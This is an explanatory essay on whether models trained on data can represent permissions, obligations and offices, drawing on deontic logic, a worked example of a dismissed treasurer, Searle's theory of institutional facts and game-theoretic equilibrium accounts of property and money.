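# Can models trained on data represent permissions, obligations and offices?

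## Deontic status and what a model can learn from data

A deontic status is a standing under rules. A person has one if they may park in a certain street, must file a tax return by April, must not enter a building site or hold the post of club secretary. Such statuses are found throughout law, companies, schools and clubs, and most of them can't be seen. Two people can sign the same form in the same way and yet do different things, because only one has the authority to sign.

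Machine-learning models learn from recorded text, logs of what people did, and the rewards or penalties that followed. People disagree about whether such a model can represent a status or only the behaviour and wording that usually accompany one. The dispute is partly about models and partly about the older question of what a status is. Some philosophers hold that rules create statuses, while others, along with many economists, hold that statuses are only stable patterns of social behaviour.

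### Obligation, permission and prohibition

Deontic logic is the branch of logic that studies what follows from statements about duties and permissions. It took its modern symbolic form in the work of the philosopher Georg Henrik von Wright in 1951. Three operators do most of the work. O(p) means that p is obligatory, P(p) that p is permitted, and F(p) that p is forbidden. The traditional scheme, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontic Logic* (2006) sets it out, starts from obligation and defines the other two with the help of "not" (¬):

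- P(p) = ¬O(¬p): an act is permitted when there is no obligation not to do it.
- F(p) = O(¬p): an act is forbidden when there is an obligation not to do it.

If nobody is ever obliged both to do a thing and not to do it, every act is exactly one of three things: obligatory, forbidden or optional. Both obligatory and optional acts are then permitted, so a member who must attend a meeting is also permitted to attend it. The assumption is open to challenge, and real rulebooks often contain conflicting duties.

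Obligation behaves in many ways like necessity. The one large difference is that whatever is necessary is true, while an obligatory act may never happen and forbidden acts happen every day. The usual formal account explains this with possible worlds, which are complete ways things could be, some of them acceptable relative to the actual world. An act is obligatory if it occurs in all of the acceptable worlds and permitted if it occurs in at least one, and the actual world need not be among them. This matters for anything that learns from data, because even a complete record of conduct describes only one world, while the status of an act depends on which worlds count as acceptable.

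Most rules also have conditions. In *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent*, a doctoral thesis on agents that follow norms, Alcaraz (2026) writes O(p | q) for an obligation to do p that applies if q is true, and uses the same form for permissions and prohibitions. The condition can be that someone holds an office, which is a position that carries duties and powers and can pass from one holder to another.

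### Ana, Ben and the vote of 1 March

Suppose an association forbids its staff to approve payments above 10,000 but makes an exception for the treasurer. In symbols, the rulebook contains F(approve) and P(approve | treasurer). In Alcaraz's terms, the permission defeats the prohibition wherever its condition holds. Ana is the treasurer, so she may approve such payments. Ben may not, but he approves several anyway. The payment software accepts his approvals, and nobody notices. On 1 March the board dismisses Ana, but she keeps approving such payments.

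In the payment log, Ana's February approvals, her March approvals and Ben's approvals look the same, because in each case someone presses a button and the money leaves the account. Only Ana's February approvals were authorised under the rules. Her authority ended on 1 March, but her behaviour did not change. Throughout February, Ben behaved just as she did without having that authority.

People's beliefs are also an unreliable guide to who has authority. A clerk who assumes that Ben has authority is wrong. If news of the vote spreads slowly, the clerks will go on believing that Ana is the treasurer, and Ana may believe it too until the board's letter arrives. A false rumour of her dismissal in February would have changed what people believed but not her authority. The board's vote could change her authority because the rules give the board a power, which is the ability to change someone's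 status by an act that the rules recognise.

The example assumes that Ana's status is something beyond what people do and believe. That is easy to accept for the first week of March. If everyone, including the board, had treated her as treasurer for another ten years, it would be much less obvious that she was not the treasurer, and rival theories of institutions disagree about such cases.

### Three correlates of a status

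Nobody can observe a status directly, so a learner has to work from its statistical correlates. These are patterns in behaviour, wording or punishment that usually accompany the status but are distinct from it.

The most plentiful evidence of deontic status in data is how often people do a thing. Most people keep most rules, so common acts are usually permitted and forbidden ones are usually rare. But frequency does not settle an act's status. A whole office may go to lunch at noon with no duty to do so, and a treasurer may hold the right to call an emergency meeting for years without using it. Language models do learn frequencies, and there is some evidence that they can learn more than that. Hu, van Paridon and Lupyan (2026), in *Failures and Successes to Learn a Core Conceptual Distinction*, studied sentences such as "tigers are striped" and "cars have radios". Both are true in general,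 but tigers have stripes because of what tigers are, whereas radios just happen to be common in cars. All the language models they tested were sensitive to how common a property was. When that was held constant, the earlier models struggled to separate the two kinds of sentence, but GPT-4 succeeded. These sentences are not about duties or permissions, so the result applies to deontic status only by analogy, but it is evidence against the idea that a system trained on text can never learn more than how often things occur.

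The second correlate is wording. People mark obligations with "must" and "ought to", and permissions with "may", but these words have other uses. Ozeki, Ando and colleagues (2025), in *Normative Reasoning in Large Language Models*, give the example "She must be an expert", which expresses the speaker's certainty, not a duty. A model that relies on the words alone will find duties where there are none. Park, Lee and Choi (2025) observed something close to this in *Deontological Keyword Bias*. When they added expressions such as "must" or "ought to" to descriptions of commonsense situations, language models judged over 90% of them to be obligations. A model can also miss norms, because they often stay implicit, as *Where Norms and References Collide* (2026) points out. A text about people following a rule may contain no deontic word. For example, a record of Ana's approvals usually won't state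 beside each one that she may give it.

Punishment looks like the most direct evidence of the three, and reinforcement learning depends on it. In this branch of machine learning, an agent acts, receives a number as its reward, and gradually learns the policy, or way of choosing actions, with the highest expected total reward. Designers who want the agent to obey a norm can subtract from the reward whenever the agent breaks it. Alcaraz objects that such training gives no guarantee of what exactly the agent has learned. For example, if an agent cares only about expected reward, a penalty of 100 for an offence detected one time in fifty is equivalent to a fee of 2 charged every time, so the agent can behave identically whether an act is prohibited or is permitted for a fee. Groups also punish acts that the rules allow, as when colleagues shun someone who has reported a fraud.

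Even when all three correlates suggest that a person has permission, the person may not have it. Ben does not have permission to approve large payments, but he does so regularly, no one tells him that he must not, and no penalty follows.

### Training text and the places where status information sits

A language model is a neural network, a mathematical function whose behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers called weights. In pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, developers feed it text and have it predict the next token, a word or part of a word. After each batch, an algorithm adjusts the weights slightly to raise the probability of the tokens that actually came next. Kandpal, Lester and colleagues (2025), in *The Common Pile v0.1*, trained two seven-billion-weight models this way, one on a trillion tokens and one on two trillion. Developers usually then train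 a model on examples of good answers. Once the model is in use, its weights normally stay fixed, and it can receive new information only through its input.

Next-token prediction applies the same objective to every sentence, whoever wrote it. In *The Democratic Ontology Deficit*, Ceresa and Ceresa (2026) object that a judicial ruling and a forum post about sentencing therefore go through identical training. The ruling gets its force from things such as who speaks and under what authority, and they argue that these belong to the situation, not to the tokens. They accept that institutions consist partly of language, but claim that the form of the words does not preserve the part that binds.

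The training objective is the same for rulings and forum posts, but a model can still learn to treat them differently. A court opinion typically opens with the name of the court, the parties and a case number, and a model that uses these cues will predict the rest of the document better than one that ignores them. Experiments are needed to determine whether such a model has learned to represent authority or only the style of authoritative documents.

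Much training text is institutions' own paperwork, though the objection also tends to suggest that it consists of people talking about institutions from the outside. The collection that Kandpal and colleagues assembled holds 6.7 million American court cases, federal regulatory documents and the debates of the British parliament, along with question-and-answer forums and years of chat logs from users of the Ubuntu operating system. *The KL3M Data Project* (Bommarito, Bommarito and Katz, 2025) lists 69,391 documents from the United States Code, the compiled federal statutes, and 219,190 documents of British legislation. A statute differs from a newspaper story about what drivers do because enacting the statute makes the rule. A source's share of the text is a poor measure of its authority. Bommarito and colleagues estimate that the United States Code supplies about one token in 19,000 of their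 collection, while company filings supply more than 70%.

Some of those filings concern particular people in particular posts. According to the US securities regulator's investor guide, the SEC's *How to Read an 8-K*, a company must disclose when a chief financial officer or another top executive is appointed, retires, resigns or is dismissed, in most cases within four business days. If Ana had been finance chief of a listed company, her dismissal would have become public text of a kind that developers train on. But she was treasurer of an association, so it may be recorded only in the minute book. And a model whose training text ends in February cannot have learned of a vote in March, even if the vote was public.

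Information about status can thus sit in a model's trained weights, in the input for a task, or in an outside record that the model or other software consults. *Explicit supply* means giving a model rules or facts about status, in the input or in a record, instead of leaving it to infer them. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) argues for the outside record for AI agents that act on someone's behalf. An instruction such as "Handle my travel" sets no spending limit and leaves open whether the agent may buy a ticket it cannot return. The paper proposes that software translate such instructions into named resources, permitted operations, and limits on value and time. It also warns against inferring authority from the fact that an operation is technically available. The payment software let Ben's approvals through, which illustrates the danger of that inference.

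It would be convenient if whatever sits in the weights were "learned" and everything else "supplied". The training text spoils this, because a statute in it states its rule outright. The input spoils it from the other side. *Reading the Room* describes an experiment of this kind: *Reading the Room* (2026) uses 48 invented norms that a simulated community enforces, among them a rule to write more than 400 words, and leaves the models to work out the norms from the interaction. The norms are new, so a model that comes to follow them cannot be drawing on what its weights already held. Where information sits and whether anyone has stated it are separate matters, as the association's case shows:

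| Where it sits | Stated outright | Only shown in conduct |
|---|---|---|
| Trained weights | A statute in the training text | Many accounts of treasurers approving payments |
| Input | The association's rules, pasted into the prompt | Last year's payment log, pasted into the prompt |
| Outside record | A register of office holders that the payment software checks | An archive of past approvals |

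### General rules and status facts

To decide whether Ana may approve a payment above 10,000 on 5 March, one needs to know that only the treasurer may approve payments of that size and that Ana is no longer treasurer. The first is a general rule, which sets out what confers a status or what a status allows and requires. The second is a status fact, which is a fact about who has which status now. General rules include constitutive rules, such as a rule that a majority vote of the board counts as a dismissal.

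A model could in principle learn the rule about treasurers from many texts, because thousands of other organisations have similar rules and the rule may stay the same for decades. The fact that Ana is treasurer concerns one person in one association. It may appear in only one line of one document, and a vote can quickly make it false. A model cannot learn whether Ana is treasurer from texts about treasurers in general, however many it is trained on.

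Whether models can learn deontic status from data depends on two separate questions, whether they can learn general rules about institutions and whether they can learn status facts. An experiment that doesn't separate the two will be hard to interpret. If a model wrongly approves Ana's payment of 5 March, it may have learned the wrong rule, perhaps that former treasurers keep their authority until the end of the year, or it may have learned the right rule but lack the line in the minutes that records the vote.

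## The view that rules create statuses

A line in the minutes can matter to Ana's authority only if a vote can change what she may do. In *The Construction of Social Reality* (1995) and *Making the Social World* (2010), the American philosopher John Searle argues that people create statuses by accepting rules and by performing acts, such as a vote, that count under those rules. If he is right, two situations can look the same and still differ in status, which may suggest that no model can learn statuses by watching what people do.

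### Brute facts and institutional facts

Searle introduces the problem with a customer who walks into a Paris café, orders a beer, drinks it, leaves some money and goes. Much of what matters in the scene would not be visible in a film of it. The waiter doesn't own the beer he serves. The customer owes the listed price even if he never sees the list, and the owner needs a licence from the French state to run the place.

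Searle distinguishes brute facts, which need no institutions, from institutional facts, which depend on them. The sun is 93 million miles from the earth whatever people agree on, but a piece of paper is a five-dollar bill only because people have the institution of money. Institutional facts still aren't matters of opinion. Someone who takes a five-dollar bill for a ten is wrong, even though there would be no bills without certain human attitudes.

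These facts depend on constitutive rules. "Drive on the right" is a regulative rule, because people could drive without it. The rules of chess are constitutive, because without them people could push bits of wood around a board, but nobody could give checkmate. Searle writes constitutive rules in the form "X counts as Y in context C", where X is the thing or act that meets the rule's condition, Y is the new status and C is the setting in which the rule holds. In his example, a bill from the Bureau of Engraving and Printing (X) counts as money (Y) in the United States (C). Hindriks points out in *Constitutive Rules, Language, and Ontology* that the rule should name the Federal Reserve instead.

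Such a rule holds because a community collectively accepts it. Forgione (2024), in *Language and deontology in social ontology*, explains that Searle uses "acceptance" to cover any form of acknowledgement. Acceptance therefore doesn't require approval, and a citizen who despises the president can still accept that she is the president.

### From paper to a paid debt

A status that exists under one rule can serve as the X of another, so constitutive rules stack. Suppose Carla borrows 20 dollars from David on Monday and promises to repay him on Friday. The repayment builds up like this:

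1. A press puts ink on a sheet of paper. So far there are only brute facts, such as the sheet's size and chemistry.
2. The Federal Reserve issues the printed paper. Under the rule about money it now counts as a 20-dollar bill, and its owner may pay with it.
3. On Friday Carla hands the bill to David. Physically, a piece of paper passes from one hand to another. Because the paper is money and Carla is repaying a loan, the movement counts as a payment.
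4. The payment equals the sum she promised, so it counts as settling the debt. Her obligation ends, and David loses his right to demand the money.

The debt arose in a similar way. On Monday Carla made some sounds, which counted as a sentence, and uttering that sentence counted as a promise. The resulting obligation lasted until Friday, though the sounds ended within seconds.

The physical events don't determine the resulting statuses by themselves. If Carla had given David the same bill as a birthday present, her hand would have moved the same way and she would still have owed him 20 dollars. She would also have owed him the money if the bill had been forged, even if neither of them ever found out.

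### Declarations and the powers they create

Searle's later work uses a theory of language to explain how statuses come into existence. *Human Social Reality and Language* sorts speech acts by how they relate words to the world. A statement is meant to match the world as it is, while an order is meant to bring the world into line with the words. A declaration does both at once. When the chair of a meeting says "The meeting is adjourned", she makes it true that the meeting is adjourned by representing it as adjourned. Similarly, American banknotes carry the sentence "This note is legal tender for all debts public and private", and the officials responsible for that sentence are creating the fact it states rather than reporting one that already existed.

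In this theory, a status function is a function that a person or object can perform only because people accept that it has a certain status. A treasurer can authorise payments because people accept her as treasurer, whereas a screwdriver works because of its shape. Searle calls the speech acts that assign such functions status function declarations, and he claims that they create all institutional facts except language itself. *Searle on social ontology* (2011) quotes the passage in which he makes this exception. According to the review of his 2010 book in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, he reinterprets constitutive rules as "standing declarations". A standing declaration can establish the general rule that a majority of the board may dismiss a treasurer. The vote of 1 March is then a single declaration that creates the status fact that Ana is no longer treasurer.

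Declarations need not be explicit. People in an office may say that they had better not decide anything until Sally arrives. By treating her as the boss, they make her the boss, without relying on an earlier rule.

For Searle, the point of creating statuses is the powers they carry. He calls these deontic powers, and they include rights, duties, permissions and authorisations. The American president, for example, may veto a bill and must report to Congress on the state of the union. Once people recognise such powers, they have reasons to act that don't depend on what they want. In Searle's example, he has promised to give a lecture, so he has a reason to get up that morning even if he would rather stay in bed.

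The claim about language is the most contested part of the theory. Colin McGinn, reviewing the 2010 book in The New York Review of Books, accepts that institutions depend on thoughts but sees no reason why people must express them in speech. Searle describes buying three beers in a pub and pushing one towards each of his friends, which makes each glass somebody's property without anyone speaking. He counts the push as a speech act, and McGinn replies that by this standard almost any act would count as one. McGinn seems right about the pub. This matters for a model that learns from text, because some statuses begin without any words to record.

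### The lost note, the counterfeit and the forgotten wedding

If statuses exist because people accept them, it is hard to see how people could be wrong about one. The philosopher Barry Smith pressed this objection in a 2003 exchange with Searle. He imagines a forger who floods Albania with fake dollars. Everyone there treats them as dollars, but they are not, and an American bank would refuse them. He also imagines a murderer who hides a house owner's body, destroys the records and convinces everybody that he owns the house. Smith writes that the murderer counts as the owner without being the owner.

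Searle replies that the objection depends on what it is meant to refute. To call a bill counterfeit is to say that it fails the criteria people have agreed to use for counting things as dollars, and those criteria override how people treat a particular bill. Almäng (2016), in *Legal Facts and Dependence on Representations*, makes this reply more precise. A community usually accepts a general condition of the form "an object which is a K is an S in C". Anything that meets the condition K has the status S, even if no one has ever thought about that particular object. For money, K normally includes physical features and the right causal history.

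This view accounts for a counterfeit bill that nobody ever detects. The bill may circulate for ten years and be incinerated with worn-out genuine bills, but it was never money, because it came from the wrong press. Its status differs from a genuine bill's only because of that origin, which never affected how anyone treated either bill.

The reverse case is a note that falls through a crack in the floor of the printing works, so that nobody spends it, accepts it or knows that it exists. If the accepted rule makes every note from the authorised press money, the lost note is money. If the rule also requires the Federal Reserve to issue the note, it is only printed paper. An observer could not tell which version of the rule is in force from how people treat this note, because nobody has any dealings with it.

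The forgotten wedding comes from the Italian philosopher Maurizio Ferraris, whose work Forgione discusses. Everyone at the ceremony has Alzheimer's disease. The wedding goes ahead as usual, and by the next morning the couple have forgotten it. After their deaths someone finds the certificate, which confirms that they were married and never knew. Searle holds that institutional facts, once created, last "as long as they are recognized", and nobody recognised this marriage. He can still count it as real if people need only keep recognising the general rule that such a ceremony makes a couple married.

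Ferraris, by contrast, thinks that social objects are recorded acts, kept in existence by a record on paper, in a computer or in somebody's memory. He and Searle agree that the couple are married as long as the certificate survives. But if the certificate burns after everyone has forgotten the marriage, on Ferraris's view nothing keeps it in existence. Forgione, siding with Searle, argues that language can make a marriage real even without recorded evidence.

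Almäng also distinguishes a status from the function that normally goes with it. An undetected forgery lacks the status of a dollar but has the function, since people can buy things with it. A damaged but genuine dollar that every Albanian shopkeeper takes for a fake has the status without the function. Ben, like the forgery, has the function without the status, since the payment software accepts his approvals. A record of behaviour is mostly a record of functions, so a model trained on it could predict very well which pieces of paper shops will accept without representing which ones are money.

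### An argument for supplying statuses

Searle did not write about training models, but his theory lends itself to an argument that a model cannot get statuses from behaviour and that people must supply them:

1. Whether someone or something has a status depends on which rules people accept and on which past acts or events met the conditions in those rules.
2. People's behaviour can be the same in two situations that differ in the accepted rules or the past acts.
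3. A learner trained only on records of behaviour will reach the same verdict wherever the records are the same.
4. Such a learner therefore misjudges the status in at least one situation in every pair that differs in status but not in the record.
5. Someone therefore has to give the learner the rules and the status facts explicitly.

Let r stand for the accepted rules, h for the history of relevant acts and b for the record of behaviour. The status is a function of rules and history, f(r, h), but the learner can only compute some function of the record, g(b). If two situations have the same b but different values of f(r, h), g must be wrong about at least one of them. Formal results on identical evidence generalise this point. More records of the same kind won't help if they are also the same in both situations.

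The step from 1–3 to 4 is valid. The premises and the move to explicit supply are more doubtful.

### Does status always depend on rules and past acts?

Almäng allows exceptions. He writes that Augusto Pinochet became president of Chile in 1974 because people widely represented him as the president, not because he met a condition in a legal code. Sally's position in the office is similar. In these cases a status depends directly on how people treat a particular person, so behaviour is very good evidence of it. The same may be true of many informal statuses, such as being the person in a family who decides where to go on holiday.

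Smith has a deeper worry about where the rules get their authority. If American banks' criteria for dollars override Albanian practice, something must give those criteria priority. If that is another rule, it needs backing too, and the regress may never end. Almäng answers that Albanians and Americans both treat the American criteria as the ones that matter. This stops the regress, but it relies on a very widespread attitude, and such attitudes tend to show in what people do.

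Hindriks asks how much of a constitutive rule is only a matter of wording. He distinguishes constitutive rules, which give the conditions for having a status, from what he calls status rules, which give the rights and duties that come with it. He then imagines a simple society with a primitive form of property, which he calls property*. Its members could accept a constitutive rule that land is the property* of whoever occupies it first, plus a status rule that the holder of property* has exclusive use of it. Or they could accept the single regulative rule that whoever occupies land first has the right to its exclusive use. With only the regulative rule, they would have no word for property*, but Hindriks argues that property* would exist just as much as it would under the other two rules.

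Hindriks grants critics of Searle that the difference between constitutive and regulative rules is linguistic, but insists that the statuses are real. Others go further and try to reduce constitutive rules to regulative ones. In a later article, *Restructuring Searle's Making the Social World*, Hindriks adds that deontic powers appear explicitly in regulative rules and only implicitly in constitutive ones. If this is correct, nobody has to teach a model the formula "X counts as Y", or even a name for each status. A model that has learned who may use which land, and under what conditions, could work out who holds property, though it would still need the concept of a right. Hindriks doesn't claim that anyone can get that concept from behaviour alone.

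### Can behaviour really be the same?

Smith's best example of behaviour not matching status is the Berlin Wall. People treated it as the border of West Berlin in almost every setting, but the legal border lay some metres away. Someone who learned the border from where people stopped walking would have put it in the wrong place, and more observations of the same kind would only have made the wrong answer seem more certain.

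What these cases show about status depends largely on how broadly "behaviour" is defined. Surveyors and diplomats behaved in ways that reflected the legal border, and printing a forged bill and holding a wedding are also behaviour. In many of the cases above, the difference is past conduct that the record leaves out. Saying this is a weaker claim than saying that status does not depend on conduct at all.

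Dispositions, meaning how people would react if something happened, narrow the gap further. Donohue (2020), in *Social Ontology and Social Normativity*, considers Belinda, who borrows a drill from Larry and promises to return it by Friday. She would still be obligated to return it if she decided to keep it, so the obligation can't consist in her intentions. Donohue explains it as prescriptive content that people share and back with dispositions to monitor compliance and to punish or blame those who don't comply. On this view, a group that accepts an obligation differs from one that doesn't in how its members would react to a breach. A record of behaviour might show this difference if it includes enough breaches, but may not if it includes none.

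General rules also have larger observable effects than single cases do. Leezenberg (2011) observes that hyperinflation or revolution can follow when people stop believing in the value of money or the legitimacy of a president. Losing a single note has no observable effect on an economy, but the collapse of the rule that makes notes money would be obvious. The claim that status can differ while behaviour stays the same is therefore strong for particular notes, couples and treasurers, but much weaker for whole institutions.

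### Text that records rules and acts

The assumption that the learner sees only behaviour is the easiest to reject for language models, because they also train on documents that state rules and report official acts. Searle's own theory strengthens this objection. If people create statuses by declarations, and officials make many of those declarations in writing, then some of these documents help create the statuses. The link is even closer for bank deposits. Searle notes that changes in the amount of money in an account consist entirely in changes in the bank's record, so a model with access to the ledger has direct data on those changes.

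Documents can also be missing or false. Between 1945 and 1949, according to material that Smith cites, East German officials blacked out old titles in the land registers or removed the pages, and wrote in new titles. After reunification, up to twelve people claimed the same property on the island of Rügen. A model trained on the altered registers would learn what the officials had written, as would any human reader who had no other source.

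### Acceptance as something to learn

Acceptance is a fact about people's minds, and psychologists and ordinary observers often learn such facts. Searle says that being money depends on observers, but that the observers' attitudes are plain features of the world. Ludwig (2020), in *The Social Construction of Legal Norms*, makes acceptance less mysterious by analysing "we intend" as individual intentions whose contents fit together, whereas Searle treats it as a basic form of thought that can't be built out of individual intentions. For example, two people on a train can play chess with bottle caps if each intends to use the same caps as the same pieces. For lasting institutions, people have general conditional intentions, such as to treat bills of a certain type as money whenever they trade.

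McGinn adds that people can infer these shared attitudes from one another's behaviour, as the drinkers in the pub infer whose beer is whose. Researchers have also begun to study the attitudes directly. *Money on My Mind* (2025) investigates how people represent money, as a case study of how they think about institutions. Searle's theory does not rule out a model learning the same attitudes from what people do and write.

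However, a model may learn only a rough version of the rule that way. Searle had presumably paid with dollars for most of his life, yet he named the wrong issuer in his rule. Most people accept the institution of money without being able to state its conditions, and leave the details to officials whose authority they also accept. To learn the exact rule, a model has to learn which officials and documents people defer to, and then what those documents contain.

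A model that knew exactly what everyone accepts would still lack many status facts, such as Ana's dismissal. The argument for supplying status facts explicitly is strongest in this case, because someone knows about the vote and can enter it in a register or put the minutes in the model's input. The argument is much weaker for the undetected counterfeit, which is otherwise the clearest case of a status without a behavioural trace. Nobody knows that the bill is false, so nobody can supply that fact. Under Searle's theory, the model must get information about rules and past acts, but the theory doesn't specify how.

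## The view that statuses are equilibria of social behaviour

Drivers hardly care whether they keep left or right, provided that everyone does the same. If the others keep right, each driver does best to keep right too. The American philosopher David Lewis built a theory of social conventions on cases like this in *Convention* (1969). The theory relies only on what each person wants and expects of the others, so nobody has to declare anything or accept that one thing counts as another.

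An equilibrium is a pattern of behaviour in which nobody gains by changing only their own part. Everyone driving on the right is an equilibrium, and so is everyone driving on the left. Economists and philosophers have since extended Lewis's account of conventions as equilibria to institutions such as property and money. If they are right, owning a field means having a certain place in a stable pattern of behaviour, and a model that has learned the pattern may have learned most of what there is to know about ownership.

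### A property game

Suppose two farmers, Eva and Finn, want to use the same piece of land, and each can either fight for it or yield. In each cell below, the first number is Eva's payoff and the second is Finn's:

| | Finn fights | Finn yields |
|---|---|---|
| Eva fights | −1, −1 | 2, 0 |
| Eva yields | 0, 2 | 1, 1 |

Biologists call this game hawk-dove, and economists call it chicken. The biologist John Maynard Smith used it to study how animals fight over territory.

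The farmers would do fairly well if both always yielded, but that pattern isn't stable, because either could get 2 instead of 1 by fighting. A pattern where one always fights and the other always yields would be stable. But the farmers are alike, so neither has any reason to be the one who always gets 0.

They could choose at random. If Finn fights with probability p, Eva can expect −p + 2(1 − p) = 2 − 3p from fighting and 1 − p from yielding. These are equal when p is one half. If each farmer fights half the time, neither can gain by changing, so this is also an equilibrium. It is a poor one, because both fight in a quarter of their meetings and each averages only 0.5.

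They can do better by acting on something that both of them can see, such as who arrived first. Let each follow the rule "fight if you arrived first, otherwise yield", and let each arrive first half the time. The first to arrive gets 2 and the other gets 0, so each averages 1, and they never come to blows. Neither gains by breaking the rule. A first arriver who yielded would get 1 instead of 2, and a second arriver who fought would get −1 instead of 0. If Finn follows the rule, Eva's average payoff depends on her strategy as follows:

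| Eva's strategy | Her average payoff |
|---|---|
| Always fight | 0.5 |
| Always yield | 0.5 |
| Fight only when first | 1 |
| Fight only when second | 0 |

This is a correlated equilibrium, in which each player acts on a signal. Robert Aumann first studied the idea in the 1970s. In the farmers' case the signal is the order of arrival, and in Lewis's driving case it is how people have driven until now.

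The farmers can do all this without the word "owner". If they introduce the word, it refers to the farmer picked out by the signal. "Eva owns the field" then conveys that she got there first, that she can use it and that Finn will keep off.

### Rules in equilibrium

The game explains how a simple form of ownership could work, but it doesn't show whether institutions in general are equilibria. In *Institutions, Rules, and Equilibria*, Hindriks and Guala argue that neither rules nor equilibria are enough on their own to explain institutions. They use a version of the property game with slightly milder payoffs, in which the arrival rule yields an average of 1.5, compared with 1 for random choice.

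Rules alone aren't enough because people ignore some of them. A French law of 1799 that banned women from wearing trousers had still not been repealed in 2010, though nobody had tried to enforce it for a long time. On many American highways the official limit is 65 miles an hour, but plenty of cars travel at up to 75. Hindriks and Guala suggest that this is an equilibrium, because it isn't worth the police's while to fine people for small excesses and drivers don't find large ones worth the risk. Someone who watched only the traffic would conclude that the limit was about 75.

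This example supports the equilibrium view as an account of what people do, but it is awkward for it as an account of legal status, because a driver doing 70 is still breaking the law. Hindriks and Guala acknowledge that any theory meant to replace the rules account has to accommodate the fact that the written limit is 65.

Equilibria alone aren't enough either, because some equilibria aren't institutions. Male speckled wood butterflies hold patches of sunlight on the forest floor. When a second male enters an occupied patch, the two skirmish briefly, and the intruder nearly always leaves. The butterflies are following the farmers' rule, but hardly anyone would say that they have property. Hindriks and Guala argue that people differ because they can represent their strategies in symbols, and can therefore switch to new signals, while the butterflies respond only to who was there first. On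 their account, an institution is a set of rules in equilibrium, which an outside observer sees as a regularity and each participant sees as an instruction to follow.

In *On ‘common-sense ontology’*, Sugden doubts that the symbols are essential. His early work on conventions grew out of Maynard Smith's research on animals, and he sees no reason to exclude animal conventions just because people don't ordinarily call them institutions. Humans and many other animals learn from experience to follow rules that tend to bring rewards. If this is enough for a convention, an agent could learn one from rewards, without reading or hearing about it.

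Hindriks and Guala also build on Hindriks's argument that a single regulative rule, giving the first occupier of land the right to its exclusive use, can do the work of a constitutive one. They split that rule in two and join the halves with a new term:

- Base rule: whoever first occupies a piece of land is its owner.
- Status rule: the owner of a piece of land has the right to its exclusive use.

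Together the two form a constitutive rule of the kind Searle describes. Deleting "owner" and rejoining the halves reverses the procedure.

The word "owner" saves the effort of listing everything an owner may typically do with land, such as plough it, harvest it, rent it out and sell it. Nobody has named the institution of driving on the left, because one rule covers it. The derivation has a weak point, though, because the rule it starts from already contains the word "right".

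### The dispute over rights

Searle (2015), in *Status functions and institutional facts*, objects to this step in the derivation, asking, "How did that 'right' get in there?" The equilibrium consists of strategies such as "use the land if you were there first, and don't if you weren't". These are instructions, and an instruction to use land doesn't entail a right to use it. An owner doesn't have to use her land at all.

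He concludes that equilibrium theorists can't pose the questions that a theory of institutions has to answer, because they take property for granted and explain only why people stick to it. He also doubts that anyone acquires land by occupying it first. He writes that the rule suits seats on a bus, but that federal law created and enforced the arrangement when the American Homestead Act of 1862 gave land to people who farmed it for five years.

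Searle's main counterexample is the duty to keep a promise. Leaving the law aside, his only reason for driving on the right is that everyone else does. But his duty to keep a promise doesn't depend on whether other people keep theirs, and for all he knows, most people break most of their promises.

Searle is right about the missing step, since a description of who uses which land doesn't entail that anyone has a right to it. His other examples are less decisive. Federal penalties change people's payoffs, so a distribution of land that the law enforces can still be an equilibrium. The stable pattern behind promising may be how people treat those who break their word, rather than how many people keep it.

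Guala and Hindriks, in *A Unified Social Ontology*, try to fit rights into the theory. They accept that land can belong to a tribe that never grazes its cattle there, as long as its members may graze there and outsiders may not. They treat a permission as the absence of a prohibition, and a prohibition as a cost, δ, that people bear if they do the forbidden thing. The cost can be a fine, other people's resentment or a guilty conscience. Suppose that, without a norm, cheating a cooperative partner yields a payoff of 3 and cooperating with that partner yields 2. If a norm adds a cost δ of at least 1 to cheating a cooperator, the cheat ends up with 2 or less, and mutual cooperation becomes an equilibrium.

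The equilibrium view explains how a norm can change what people do, but not what makes something an obligation. A fine and a fee of the same size have the same effect on behaviour, though only the fine punishes the breach of an obligation. Hindriks and Guala deliberately leave this question open. *Understanding institutions* (2015), their reply to Searle and other critics, holds that a theory of institutions should be compatible with different theories of normativity, that is, of what gives rules their force. Separating the two kinds of theory is reasonable, but it sets aside the question Searle considers central.

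Other commentators disagreed about which half of the combined theory is fundamental. Binmore (2014), in *Institutions, rules and equilibria*, argues that it is Lewis's equilibrium theory, and that the ordinary concept of equilibrium is good enough for it. Hodgson (2015), in *On defining institutions*, defines institutions as systems of rules and objects to defining anything by the behaviour it happens to produce. A bird on a branch is still a bird, and a firm still exists when its workers go on holiday. In both cases, he argues, the capacity for the behaviour is what matters. His argument applies to deontic powers, because a log of behaviour records only the powers that people have used.

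Aoki (2015), in *Why is the equilibrium notion essential for a unified institutional theory?*, broadly supports Hindriks and Guala. He holds that institutions take the form of linguistic representations that summarise how people are playing the game and bring that summary to the players' minds. This is encouraging for language models because, if Aoki is right, much of what people say and write about property is part of how property works, and a model trained on it learns from the institution itself.

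### Statuses as incentives

Smit, Buekens and du Plessis, in *Developing the Incentivized Action View of Institutional Reality*, go further and define institutional objects without mentioning rights. They propose that a person owns a thing if other people have an incentive not to interfere with that person's use of it. Money is whatever people have an incentive to acquire for exchange, and a border is a line between two areas towards which people have different incentives. These definitions apply whether the incentive comes from the police, fear of the neighbours or a moral belief.

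Smit and colleagues treat promises in the same way. They imagine a society that has no word for promising but whose members say things like "I will go to the party. If I don't, you may think ill of me." Inviting blame gives the speaker a stronger reason to go and the listener a stronger reason to rely on him. They think promising is nothing more than this.

They then use ownership and agreements to build a company on a desert island. Alex has a bucket and pays Bob ten shells to fetch water, which Alex sells for twenty. When Alex runs out of shells, Carol provides ten for Bob's wages. In return she gets one shell a day from the profits, and if Alex stops paying she may take the bucket but nothing else. The island now has a limited liability company with an employee and an investor, and every part of it consists of people with reasons to act in certain ways.

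The account would make statuses much easier to learn, because incentives are visible in what people do and what happens to them afterwards. But it has strange implications for authority. Smit and colleagues accept that if one castaway is so strong that nobody can stop him using whatever he likes, he owns the whole island. By the same reasoning, Ben has the authority to approve large payments, because the software lets them through and nobody penalises him.

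Their answer to this kind of objection is that they are describing ownership in practice, not legal title. Traders in seventeenth-century Amsterdam dealt in contracts that the law didn't yet recognise or had banned, and economists still sensibly say that the traders owned them. This is a good defence of the account as social science, but it doesn't help an auditor, who needs to know whether the association's rules allowed Ben to approve the payments.

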